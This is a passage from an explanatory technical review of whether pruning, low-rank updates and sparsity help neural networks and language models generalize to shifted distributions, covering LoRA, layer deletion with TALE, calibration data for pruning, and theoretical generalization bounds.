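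*Model soups need only one ingredient* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2026) truncated the updates from fine-tuning CLIP image models on ImageNet and tested the models on five datasets with natural shifts, including sketches and ImageNet-A. Truncation lowered accuracy on both ImageNet and the shifted data, even when the truncated updates kept 95% of their energy. On 20 smaller image tasks, by contrast, keeping a few directions was enough for nearly full accuracy.

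The two results don't conflict if small directions hold shortcuts in one case and useful detail in the other. Fine-tuning on a narrow text task may need few directions, while learning 1,000 classes of photographs needs many. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' method, MonoSoup, therefore reweights the large and small directions instead of deleting any. It raised average accuracy on the shifted data by about 1% over the strongest baseline, and by up to 8% for weaker models.

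### Is LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning?

LoRA replaces a frozen matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + BA,

and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, B and A together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W₀.

Sun and Troitskii found that LoRA did not have a smaller gap than full fine-tuning on CivilComments, which suggests that a low-rank update isn't enough to avoid shortcuts. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, LoRA networks with ranks from 16 to 256 stayed close to the fully fine-tuned one in both accuracy and gap. In all three models, truncating a full update gave a smaller gap than LoRA at similar accuracy, though the advantage shrank in larger models. The researchers think this is because LoRA has to fit the task and the shortcut into the same few directions from the start, so the two never separate, but they haven't tested this directly.

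*Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri--Rao Product* (2025) similarly proposes that rank-limited methods overfit the strongest features of the training data. It introduces KRAdapter, an adapter whose updates have a higher effective rank. To compare methods, it divides the gain in OOD accuracy by the gain in ImageNet accuracy, both relative to the model before fine-tuning. A method that gains 10 points on ImageNet and 4 on shifted data would score 0.4. But KRAdapter's updates are smaller than those of other adapters, and this alone may protect OOD accuracy, so a better score wouldn't show that higher rank was responsible.

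LoRA could still cause less forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning. Any input x for which Ax = 0 gets the same output from the layer as before. At rank 16, this holds for at least 4,080 of the 4,096 independent input directions. This is a reason to expect less forgetting, but earlier abilities may depend on the remaining directions. Sun and Troitskii tested their models only on the fine-tuning tasks, so they didn't measure forgetting.

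### Pushing rank up or down during training

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, changed the rank of image classifiers in both directions. Their RankMin procedure repeatedly replaces a trained network's matrices with low-rank approximations and retrains it. RankMax instead clips the largest singular values, which makes the values more equal and so raises the effective rank:

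effective rank = (sum of singular values) / √(sum of squared singular values).

For singular values of 10 and 1 this is 1.09, and for two equal values it is 1.41.

The researchers tested robustness with adversarial attacks, which search for the tiny change to each image that does the most harm. Robustness to these attacks is different from robustness to blur or new domains. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. Adversarial training means training on attacked images.

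| Training | Rank | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 94.66 | 31.98 |
| Ordinary | Lowered | 94.44 | 31.53 |
| Ordinary | Raised | 93.66 | 22.01 |
| Adversarial | Unchanged | 79.37 | 74.27 |
| Adversarial | Lowered | 78.34 | 73.19 |
| Adversarial | Raised | 80.00 | 74.92 |

Raising the rank lowered accuracy under attack by ten points with ordinary training, but with adversarial training the high-rank network did best by a small margin. Lowering the rank never improved results, including in a ResNet-18 without skip connections. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank has little to do with how well such networks perform. Their experiments changed rank only late in training, so they are weaker evidence about networks that have low rank from the start.

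Some evidence links rank to ordinary test performance. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examines weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared singular values. More weight decay lowered the rank, and lower rank correlated very roughly with better generalisation, until the rank became too low and performance collapsed. But weight decay also shrinks the weights, so lower rank may not be what improved generalisation.

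### When a rank limit prevents overfitting

George and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, set an exact limit on rank and worked out when it should help. Diffusion models generate data by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a score network estimates how to move the noisy sample towards realistic data. George and Macris gave this network a fixed linear part and a trainable correction of rank at most r.

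Suppose each sample has 200 coordinates but real data vary in only 60 independent directions. The network has to learn to remove noise from the other 140, so its correction needs a rank of 140. If the rank is capped below 140, some noise remains. If the cap is higher than 140, the network can also fit chance patterns in the training sample.

The experimental results broadly fit this reasoning. Training error always fell as the rank limit rose. When there were more training examples than directions of real variation, test error generally fell until the limit reached the needed rank, then levelled off or rose. With fewer examples than directions, the network treated real directions missing from the training examples as noise, and limiting the rank didn't prevent this. The thresholds weren't sharp, and in some settings raising the limit increased test error even below the needed rank.

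All of this concerns test data from the training distribution. George and Macris did not test whether a shift that introduces new directions of variation causes the same mistake, but it might well, since the network would have learned to remove those directions as noise.

### Shrinking a direction instead of deleting it

Yao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization*, prove that weakening a well-chosen direction can reduce OOD error. They shrink a network's internal features h along a direction u that reveals which environment an example came from:

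new features = h − (1 − ε)(u·h)u.

The part of h along u shrinks to a fraction ε of its size, and everything else stays the same. This doesn't lower the rank for any ε above zero. Setting ε = 0 deletes that part of h entirely.

Shrinking the features along u to ε times their size matters only if the classifier that uses them is trained with a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, the classifier can multiply its weight along u by 1/ε and cancel the change. If the penalty is λ times the sum of squared weights, the shrinking is equivalent to leaving the features alone and raising the penalty coefficient along u from λ to λ/ε², which is 100 times as large at ε = 0.1.

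The proof that this lowers OOD error covers a simple case with two features. One is the true label plus noise. The other has a correlation r with the label in training and none in the test. If the noise and both signals have a variance of 1, r = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the paper's formulas give these squared errors:

| Size of the spurious feature (ε) | Weight on the true feature | Weight on the spurious feature | Training error | Test error |
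|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

With the unchanged features, the test error is above 1, which is the error from always predicting zero. Shrinking the spurious feature brings the test error close to the best possible value of 0.5 but raises the training error.

The benefit depends on choosing the right direction. In another example from the paper, u carries the signal, and shrinking it to a tenth raises the error from 0.67 to 0.86. Truncation by singular value does not distinguish these cases. Yao and colleagues find u by training a second network to predict each example's environment from the features, then training the first network to make that prediction harder.

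Their experiments use graphs, such as molecules. On GOOD-Motif, a synthetic benchmark, shrinking raised OOD accuracy from 65.9% to 69.6% over three runs, close to the best competing method's 70.1%. On drug-discovery data, where the researchers had to infer the environments by clustering, their method beat the other methods that learn features without class labels in 17 of 18 comparisons.

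## Does pruning help language models on unfamiliar tasks?

Deleting a few whole layers from a language model can raise its accuracy on a task unlike its recent training, in some tests by seven percentage points or more. However, finding out which layers to delete requires labelled examples of the new task. Removing many individual weights usually makes language models worse, and which abilities they keep depends heavily on the sample text used to guide the pruning.

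### Deleting layers one at a time

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the model's internal state. If h is the state that enters a layer and Δ(h) is what the layer adds, the next layer receives

h + Δ(h).

Deleting the layer sets Δ(h) to zero, so the state passes through unchanged and the rest of the model still runs. Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, built a method called TALE (task-aware layer elimination) on this:

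1. Delete each layer in turn, and measure the accuracy of each shortened model on labelled examples from the target task.
2. Make the deletion that gives the highest accuracy permanent.
3. Repeat with the remaining layers until accuracy falls below a set limit, and keep the best model found.

The method is greedy, because it takes the best single deletion at each step and never reconsiders an earlier one. It involves no retraining.

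TALE improved zero-shot accuracy (with no worked examples in the prompt) for five models on nine benchmarks, but some of the largest gains may have little to do with reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 39% to 59% on GSM8K-Hard, a set of school maths word problems, after TALE removed only its third layer. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the full model scored 60.7% and no deletion improved its score. Lucie 7B rose from 13% to 54% on MMLU. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the full model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form.

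Format can't explain all of the gains, because Llama's BoolQ score also rose from 82.4% to 87.6% in a test that only compares the probabilities of the permitted answers.

### A shift of known size

In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma and colleagues (not the Sharma of LASER) propose that TALE helps only on data unlike what a model has adapted to. To test this on a model whose training distribution they knew exactly, they trained a 12-layer transformer to predict y for a new x, given a prompt of points from a straight line, y = ax + b. In training, a, b and x all lay between −1 and 1. They then widened the range of a and b and ran TALE separately for each range.

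| Range of a and b | Layers removed | Full model's squared error | Pruned error ÷ full error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 (training) | 0 | 0.000008 | 1.00 |
| ±1.5 | 0 | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| ±1.6 | 1 | 0.0042 | 0.94 |
| ±2 | 2 | 0.041 | 0.85 |
| ±3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| ±5 | 4 | 5.05 | 0.86 |
| ±10 | 4 | 33.8 | 0.93 |

When coefficients were drawn from a range twice as wide as in training (±2), pruning lowered the error from 0.04054 to 0.03440, or about 15%. On the training range, the same pruned model's error was 0.011770, nearly 1,500 times the 0.000008 measured before pruning. A quarter of the lines in the ±2 test have both coefficients within the training range, so pruning must have lowered the error on the other three-quarters by about 22%.

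Pruning didn't help with mild shifts. At ±1.5 the full model's error was already 200 times its training level, but TALE found nothing worth removing. At ±10 the full model had nearly stopped working, with an error close to the roughly 44 that always answering zero would give, and pruning only brought it down to about 31. A second model, trained with a different optimiser, gave similar results from ±3 upwards, but at ±2 pruning raised its error by 2%.

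### Mathematics and code specialists

Sharma and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS for either mathematics or code. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after TALE. The familiar test is MATH500 for the maths models and Code Alpaca for the code models.

| Specialist | Familiar test | MMLU mathematics | BoolQ | MMLU college computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
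| Maths, 8B | 87.5 → 87.5 | 36.7 → 44.1 | 83.7 → 86.7 | – |
| Maths, 120B | 94.0 → 94.0 | 47.0 → 54.0 | 93.0 → 94.0 | – |
| Code, 8B | 55.0 → 51.0 | 43.0 → 45.4 | – | 53.0 → 61.0 |
| Code, 120B | 81.0 → 78.0 | 41.0 → 44.6 | – | 78.0 → 81.0 |

No deletion improved any specialist on its familiar test, but every specialist improved on the other tests. The 8B maths specialist is an odd case because, before pruning, it solved 87.5% of MATH500, a set of competition problems, but only 36.7% of multiple-choice school mathematics questions. The low score was probably due to the question format rather than the mathematics. The 8B code specialist scored 43.0% on the same questions before pruning, and TALE raised the maths specialist to roughly that level. Pruning may therefore have undone a side effect of fine-tuning, much as truncating a fine-tuning update can move a model back towards its pretrained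 state. This explanation doesn't fit the 120B models, because the maths specialist scored higher than the code specialist before pruning.

The paper is also inconsistent about the 120B maths specialist. Its results table lists MMLU mathematics as an unfamiliar test, but its text describes that test as the familiar one and reports the seven-point gain as a gain on all of MMLU.

The claim that pruning never helps on familiar data also conflicts with the earlier work. Naim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K, then deleted two layers, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 42.7% to 50.9%. Deletion after fine-tuning also raised scores on three other tasks by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Deletion may help whenever a model has learned a task badly, whether or not it was trained on that task, but the 8B code specialist scored only 55% on its own task and gained nothing from pruning.

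### Do some layers amplify the unfamiliar?

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gains to changes in the model's internal states. At each layer, they measured how far the state of the last token (a word or piece of a word) lay from the states of earlier tokens. In the 8B maths specialist, after layer 14, the distances became larger for MMLU questions than for MATH500 questions. Deleting the five layers that TALE chose (10, 21, 22, 24 and 25) brought the MMLU distances back towards those for MATH500.

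On this account, later layers have learned to work with states of a certain size and spread, and some layers push the states of unfamiliar inputs further outside that range. A layer that enlarges states by 8% has little effect alone, but five such layers in a row enlarge them by 47%.

The researchers fitted a matrix to predict each layer's output from its input, then measured how much the matrix enlarged the state. Layer 3 typically multiplied the size of a state by 1.22 on MMLU mathematics questions and by 8.49 on MMLU religion questions. The weights are the same in both cases, so how much a layer enlarges the state depends on its input.

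But TALE keeps layer 3, and two of the layers it deletes had typical gains of only 1.08 and 1.09, so strong amplification doesn't explain which layers it deletes. The researchers point to a subtler difference. Layer 21, which TALE deletes, enlarged almost every state slightly, while layer 8, which it keeps, shrank about as many as it enlarged. They haven't checked whether this pattern holds for the other layers.

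The evidence is clearer for the small regression model, which was trained on x between 0 and 1 and tested on x between −1 and 0. The researchers deleted each of its 12 layers in turn and compared how the internal states varied on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Nine deletions lowered the error, and only those nine made the two patterns of variation more alike. Deleting the first layer lowered the error most, by 43%.

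The researchers also argue that pruning restores the familiar spread of states rather than merely shrinking them. A case where pruning increased the distances would be good evidence for this. The paper's text describes such a case, but the caption of the plot it refers to describes the distances shrinking.

### Turning a layer down, or undoing it

Two further experiments intervene on the 8B maths specialist directly. The first reduces a layer's contribution gradually, by replacing h + Δ(h) with

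h + αΔ(h).

Setting α = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and setting α = 0 deletes the layer. As α fell from 1 to 0 for one of the layers that TALE selects, accuracy on MMLU mathematics went from 36.7% to 37.4%, 37.0%, 37.8%, 37.8% and finally 38.9%. Sharma and colleagues take this nearly steady rise as evidence that the size of the layer's contribution causes the harm.

The rise is very small, however. MMLU's high-school mathematics test has 270 questions, so these scores mean 99, 101, 100, 102, 102 and 105 right answers. Deleting the full set of layers increased the number of right answers by 20, which is more convincing. A steady rise would also fit any explanation in which the layer adds something unhelpful.

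The second experiment keeps the layer and adds a correction after it, a matrix that approximately reverses the layer's effect. Correcting layer 24 raised accuracy from 36.0% to 37.5%, close to the 37.8% from deleting the layer. Random rotations in the same place reduced accuracy to about chance. Correcting all five layers recovered 3.1 of the 7.4 points, less than half, although the paper describes the accuracy as "largely restored".

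Applying a layer and then its approximate inverse has nearly the same effect as deleting the layer, so this result mostly confirms that deletion helps. A better test of the explanation would be to build a correction using only the normal size and spread of familiar states, without TALE's choice of layers. If that also raised accuracy on MMLU, the mismatch would be the likely cause.

### Choosing layers with examples from the new task

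TALE needs about 500 to 1,500 labelled examples of the target task, so the person pruning the model must already know the task, even if it is unfamiliar to the model. Like LASER's rank reduction, TALE is therefore a way of adapting to a known task. This differs from the corruption experiments, where nobody uses the test corruptions to choose the mask.

Someone with that many examples could also consider fine-tuning. In Naim and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B worked better than deleting layers on all four tasks where they tried both. On Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the original model scored 53.8%, compared with 56.7% after deleting layers with TALE and 85.0% after fine-tuning. Deleting layers also makes the model faster, and combining the two methods usually worked slightly better than fine-tuning alone.

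In the regression task, Sharma and colleagues pruned models for coefficients of ±2 and ±3, then tested them on ranges from ±4 to ±10. The pruned models' errors were 0.82 to 0.93 times the full model's, so the benefit of pruning for one shift did transfer, but only to larger versions of the same shift.

An 8B language model pruned for high-school mathematics scored 68% on high-school computer science, compared with 66% for the full model. The computer science test has 100 questions, so the difference is two answers.

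Naim and colleagues got less encouraging results when they deleted the same layers for a whole group of related tasks. They chose layers that TALE could remove in at least three-quarters of the tasks in the group. Accuracy fell on four of six tasks, including from 72.2% to 64.7% on CommonsenseQA, and rose by less than a point on the other two, even though they had used these same tasks to choose the layers. The test was somewhat harsh, because the layers came from TALE's most heavily pruned models, which are meant only to match the original accuracy.

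### Is any task unfamiliar to a pretrained model?

Sharma and colleagues define unfamiliar tasks only relative to the fine-tuning data. This definition is loose enough that they classify MMLU mathematics as out-of-distribution in their accuracy tests but "near-ID" in their analysis of layer 3, where religion questions are the distant case. The reasoning also becomes circular if researchers take a gain from pruning as a sign that a benchmark was unfamiliar, because then no result could count against the theory.

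Good performance on a benchmark doesn't prove that a model can handle unfamiliar tasks either. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

One solution is to train a language model from scratch on text known to lack something that the test will include. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typos to a chosen share of the words in the test. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo doesn't also change how the text is divided into tokens. Running TALE on such a model would show whether the regression results extend to language when researchers control the size of the shift.

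### Deleting the most influential neurons

Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, removed the neurons in a single layer that most influenced the model's answers, whereas most pruning methods remove the least influential ones. They reasoned that some influential neurons carry shortcuts from earlier training that mislead the model on a new task.

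They estimated a neuron's influence by raising its weight w from zero to its full value and adding up the effect on M, the score of the model's preferred answer:

influence = w × ∫₀¹ (∂M/∂w at αw) dα.

They then tried removing the top 5% to 40% of neurons in each layer and kept the most accurate version. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations of three models and six tasks. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 75.2% to 82.4% on BoolQ, while removing random neurons barely changed accuracy.

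The whole procedure used only ten examples of the target task. Measuring influence needs no labels, but choosing the best layer does. With ten examples and 256 combinations of layer and pruning amount for Llama, many combinations must tie, so the consistency of the gains is surprising. The experiments test each pruned model on the task that guided its pruning, so they don't show that the deleted neurons were shortcuts or that the model would do better on other tasks.

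### Single weights and the text that selects them

Methods that remove individual weights from language models usually aim to save memory. Two common ones, Wanda and SparseGPT, estimate which weights matter by running a small sample of unlabeled text, called calibration data, through the model. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the activations it receives, and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones. The most important shift here is between the calibration data and the task the model later performs.

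Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how much the calibration text can affect the results in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*. They removed 60% of Llama 3.1 8B's weights with SparseGPT, using 128 passages of calibration text each time and no retraining. The table shows the pruned model's score as a percentage of the dense model's. The last column averages scores for the same four abilities on benchmarks that were not used to design the calibration sets.

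| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths | Average | Average, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| Equal mix of four kinds | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 | 64.4 |

The model lost almost all of its ability to write code when the calibration text was web pages from C4, a common default. A mixed sample preserved much more, but every average was still far below the dense model's performance. At 30% sparsity, the mix kept 97.9% of that performance and C4 kept 93.3%, so the choice of calibration text matters much less when pruning is light. It also matters less for Wanda, whose averages at 60% sparsity were all between 34% and 39%.

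The commonsense scores understate the damage because they come from multiple-choice tests, where a model can keep much of its score by guessing. If a dense model scores 80% on a two-choice test, a pruned model that guesses at random still keeps 62.5% of that score, whereas one that can no longer write working code scores zero on a coding test. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports more generally that pruned language models often keep their performance on tasks that don't require writing text but fail on those that do.

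Calibrating on text from the intended task can sacrifice other abilities. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), calibrating on maths data helped a reasoning model keep its mathematical ability but left it 2.2% worse on GPQA Diamond, a science test, than calibrating on ordinary pretraining text did. Matching the calibration text to the task's language is also unreliable. *Frequency Matters* (2026) found that models compressed with Chinese text did better on the Spanish version of MMLU than models compressed with Spanish text. According to *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024), calibrating in the target language mainly helps a model predict text in that language and doesn't necessarily preserve its accuracy on tasks.

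A model pruned without any examples from the test task can occasionally beat its dense original. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that pruning a mixture-of-experts model with C4 as the calibration data raised its score from 56.3% to 61.7% on MMLU and from 36.5% to 38.9% on MathQA. C4 is general web text, so target-task examples can't explain these gains. The results are preliminary and cover two benchmarks, so the experiment would be worth repeating on tasks that require the model to write code or long answers.

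## What does theory prove about smaller networks on new distributions?

Theory gives good reason to expect small networks to do about as well on new data as on their training data if both come from the same distribution. If the new data come from a different distribution, the known theorems don't rule out an advantage for small networks, but they guarantee one only under assumptions about the shift, and a network's being small doesn't make those assumptions true.

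### Counting the networks that could have fitted by luck

A network can fit its training data by luck, and luck is more likely when there are more networks to choose from. A short argument turns this into a guarantee:

1. Before seeing the training data, choose a way to write networks as strings of bits. At most 2ᵇ networks have a description of b bits.
2. Take any one of these networks and draw n random training examples. The chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²), by a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality.
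3. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵇ networks is therefore at most 2ᵇe^(−2nε²).
4. Set this chance equal to a small number δ and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with a b-bit description then satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

In this example, the network has 1,000,000 possible weights of 8 bits each, there are 50,000 training images, and δ = 1%. A sparse network needs fewer bits for its weights, but its description must also include the mask. At 90% sparsity, the weights take 800,000 bits and the mask takes about 469,000.

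| Network | Bits | Largest gap between training and true error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8,000,000 | 745 |
| 90% sparse | 1,269,000 | 297 |
| 99.9% sparse | 19,400 | 37 |

Pruning 90% of the weights lowers the limit on the gap between training and test accuracy, but the limit stays above 100 points and so guarantees nothing. At 99.9% sparsity the limit falls below 100 points, but it is useful only if the network still fits its training images. Lowering the limit to 10 points would require describing the whole network in about 180 bytes. More refined methods give tighter limits, and some give informative guarantees for practical networks, partly by compressing them.

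### Bounds that depend on rank

Low-rank matrices also have short descriptions because they take fewer numbers to store. For a deep network with L layers of width W, counting weights gives a bound on the required number of training examples that grows like W²L². *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) proves a bound that grows like WrL² when every matrix has rank r. At width 1,000 and rank 50, this bound is 20 times smaller, but with ten layers it is still 5 million examples, before constant and logarithmic factors.

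Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so Ledent and colleagues also use a softer version of rank:

soft rank = Σ (σᵢ/σ₁)ᵖ, with p between 0 and 2.

At p = 0, the soft rank is the ordinary rank. Suppose a matrix has 50 singular values of 1 and 950 of 0.001. Its rank is 1,000, but its soft rank at p = 0.5 is only about 80. The proof splits each matrix into a part with the large singular values and a part with the small ones. It counts parameters for the first part and uses the small size of the second. But when p is above zero, the bound also grows with the product of the layers' largest singular values, which can be huge in a deep network. The bound holds for all values of p at once, so one can pick the best value after training.

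A dense network may benefit from this without any truncation. Ledent and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about networks with no non-linear functions, whose L layers multiply into a single matrix. Penalising the squared weights of the layers has the same effect as penalising Σσᵢ^(2/L), where the σᵢ are that matrix's singular values. With ten layers the exponent is 0.2, so the penalty is close to a penalty on rank.

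Similar results exist for LoRA, where r is the rank of the update. *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) shows that, with n training examples, the gap between training and true error grows like √(r/n), so quadrupling the rank doubles the gap. *Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) obtains a rate of rd/n for d × d matrices, under stronger assumptions about the shape of the loss.

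All of these bounds assume that the test examples come from the training distribution, as step 2 of the counting argument does. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because its test images are coloured differently from its training images. If a classifier must use either colour or shape, one bit describes it. With 50,000 training images, the counting bound then puts the colour classifier's true error at most 0.7 percentage points above its training error of about 15%. This bound is correct for new images coloured in the same way as the training images, but the classifier's error on the test set is 90%.

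### A bound that includes the shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard bound for a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, and used on another, the target. For every classifier h in a set H of allowed classifiers,

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½d + λ.

Here d is the divergence between the source and target distributions, measured using the classifiers in H. Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on source and target data, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

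The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

- On target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
- They disagree on target data at most ½d more often than on source data.
- On source data they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding up these errors gives the bound.

Removing classifiers from H never raises the divergence, which is a maximum over pairs of classifiers, and never lowers the joint error, which is a minimum over classifiers. The table shows both quantities for the colour and shape classifiers, using the proportions in Colored MNIST. The two classifiers disagree on 32.5% of training images and 70% of test images, so ½d is 37.5 points when H contains both.

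| Allowed classifiers | Training selects | Source error (%) | ½d | λ | Limit on target error (%) | Actual target error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | 15 | 37.5 | 50 | 102.5 | 90 |
| Shape only | Shape | 25 | 0 | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Colour only | Colour | 15 | 0 | 105 | 120 | 90 |

Both smaller sets have zero divergence, because each contains only one classifier, which can't disagree with itself. But the limit falls only if the set keeps the shape classifier. Keeping the colour classifier instead more than doubles the joint error and raises the limit. The bound therefore allows a smaller set to do better under shift, depending on which classifier it keeps. A lower limit doesn't prove a lower error, since the real error can be far below the limit, as it is for the shape classifier.

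The same reasoning applies to pruning. Every network with at most K nonzero weights is also a possible dense network, so limiting the number of nonzero weights shrinks the set. However, if the training data determine the mask, the set must include every network the method could have produced with any mask. That set is still very large, and its divergence may be hardly any lower than that of the dense networks.

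One can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell source examples from target ones, but estimating the joint error requires labels from the target. Someone who prunes a network for an unknown shift can therefore, at best, measure the divergence, which pruning may reduce, but can't check whether pruning has increased the joint error.

Sazdar and colleagues cite a 2023 theoretical analysis as showing that standard pruning increases the discrepancy between domains. If "discrepancy" means the distance between domains in one network's internal features, this result is compatible with Ben-David and colleagues' bound. That distance can grow in one network even while the maximum over all allowed classifiers falls.

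### The theorems behind the CARD hypothesis

Diffenderfer and colleagues offer theoretical support for their finding that sparse networks can be as robust as dense ones. Their first theorem builds on earlier work about subnetworks of random networks. Take a trained dense network with ℓ layers of width w that is already accurate and robust. Then a random network with binary weights, 2ℓ layers and a width of order

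ℓw^1.5/ε + ℓw ln(ℓw/δ)

contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, a subnetwork whose outputs differ from the dense network's by at most ε.

The random network has to be very large. For ten layers of width 100, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 20 layers of width about 110,000, ignoring constant factors. Later work has reduced the required size. In their experiments, Diffenderfer and colleagues searched inside a network the same size as the dense one, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

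The theorem can only show that the subnetwork roughly matches the dense network. If no output score differs by more than ε, both networks predict the same class whenever the dense network's top score leads by more than 2ε. Except in near-ties, the subnetwork makes the same predictions as the dense network, including the same mistakes on corrupted images. So the theorem can't explain why edge-popup sometimes beats the dense network by two or three points.

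The theorem also doesn't show that the subnetwork is smaller than the dense network. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025) points out that in theorems of this kind, the subnetwork has about as many weights as the network it imitates. It is sparse only compared with the huge random network that contains it. The theorem also proves only that such a subnetwork exists, not that edge-popup or biprop will find it.

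Their other main theorem concerns the CARD-Decks, the ensembles of pruned networks trained on differently altered images. It measures a network's robustness on a set of images as the average distance from each image to the nearest one that the network gets wrong. The cost of a shift is the change in this average between the altered training images and the corrupted test images. The theorem states that

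cost of the shift ≤ Wasserstein distance between the altered and the corrupted images.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the altered images would have to be moved to turn them into the corrupted ones. The bound holds because moving an image by some distance changes its distance to the nearest error by at most that much. This is true of every classifier, so the bound is the same for dense and sparse ones.

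The theorem does support training on varied images. Adding more images altered in the same way won't reduce the Wasserstein distance to zero, but altering images in a different way may bring the training images closer to the corruption. Diffenderfer and colleagues conclude that a deck that picks the networks with the closest training images is "provably better" than a single network. This conclusion is too strong, because picking the closest images minimises only one penalty in a lower limit on robustness. The limit has two other terms, and a network with a lower limit can still be more robust.

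### A theorem that uses sparsity directly

Ben-David and colleagues' bound can be useless even for a trivial shift. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then tested on photographs where that pixel is yellow. One classifier might tell cats from dogs, and another might do the same but swap its answers when the pixel is yellow. The two agree on every training photograph but disagree on every test photograph, so if H contains both, ½d is 100 points and the bound guarantees nothing, though nobody would expect a real network to fail because of one pixel.

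Aaronson and colleagues avoid this by considering only classifiers that depend on at most k of the n input features. In the simplest case, the correct rule f is also this sparse, and the labels contain no errors. Their theorem says that, with high probability, every such classifier that fits all the training examples has an error of at most ε on the test distribution, given about

(D + k ln n)/ε

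training examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. D is the VC dimension of the classifiers on any k features, a standard measure of how flexible they are. As in the SparseIRM proofs, the number of features appears only inside a logarithm.

The guarantee covers any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features that f or the learned classifier h uses. All other features can change completely, because changing a feature that neither f nor h uses can't affect how often they disagree.

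Sparsity helps because at most 2k features need to keep the same joint distribution. It doesn't ensure that the classifier picks features that meet this condition. If colour predicted the digit perfectly in training, a colour classifier would be as sparse as a shape classifier and would fit the training data just as well. But the guarantee would fail for the colour classifier because the joint distribution of colour and shape changes between training and test, even if half the images are red in both sets.

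A more general version allows partial overlap and labels with errors. Suppose every set of feature values that is common enough in the test was at least r times as common in training. The limit on test error then becomes

(lowest possible training error + λ)/r + ε.

With a lowest training error of 5%, a joint error of 12% and r = 0.5, the bound is 34% plus ε. Like the older bound, it includes the joint error, and limiting the number of features can raise that error.

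This is sparsity of inputs, and a network with sparse weights can still use every input. Suppose a first layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, and a random mask removes 90% of its weights. Each input keeps about 100 connections, and the chance that a given input loses all 1,000 is 0.9^1000, or practically zero. The network still uses every input, so the theorem gives it no advantage over a dense one. Even at 99.9% sparsity, only about 37% of the inputs would lose every connection.

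The theorem extends more naturally to low-rank networks. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version for classifiers of the form g(Wx), where W has k rows. A network whose first weight matrix has rank k can be written this way, whatever the rank of its later layers. The guarantee holds under any change in the input distribution along directions that affect neither Wx nor the correct label. This is consistent with the earlier example, where truncation helped only if the deleted direction carried noise.

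### An illustration with census data

Aaronson and colleagues also trained a logistic regression model on census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and tested it on data from Texas. They penalized the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The table shows how accuracy, averaged over the two classes, changed as they relaxed the penalty.

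| Features used (of 711) | California, held-out data (%) | Texas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| 102 | 87.5 | 86.8 |
| 311 | 87.7 | 86.5 |
| 604 | 87.7 | 85.4 |
| 672 | 87.7 | 82.9 |
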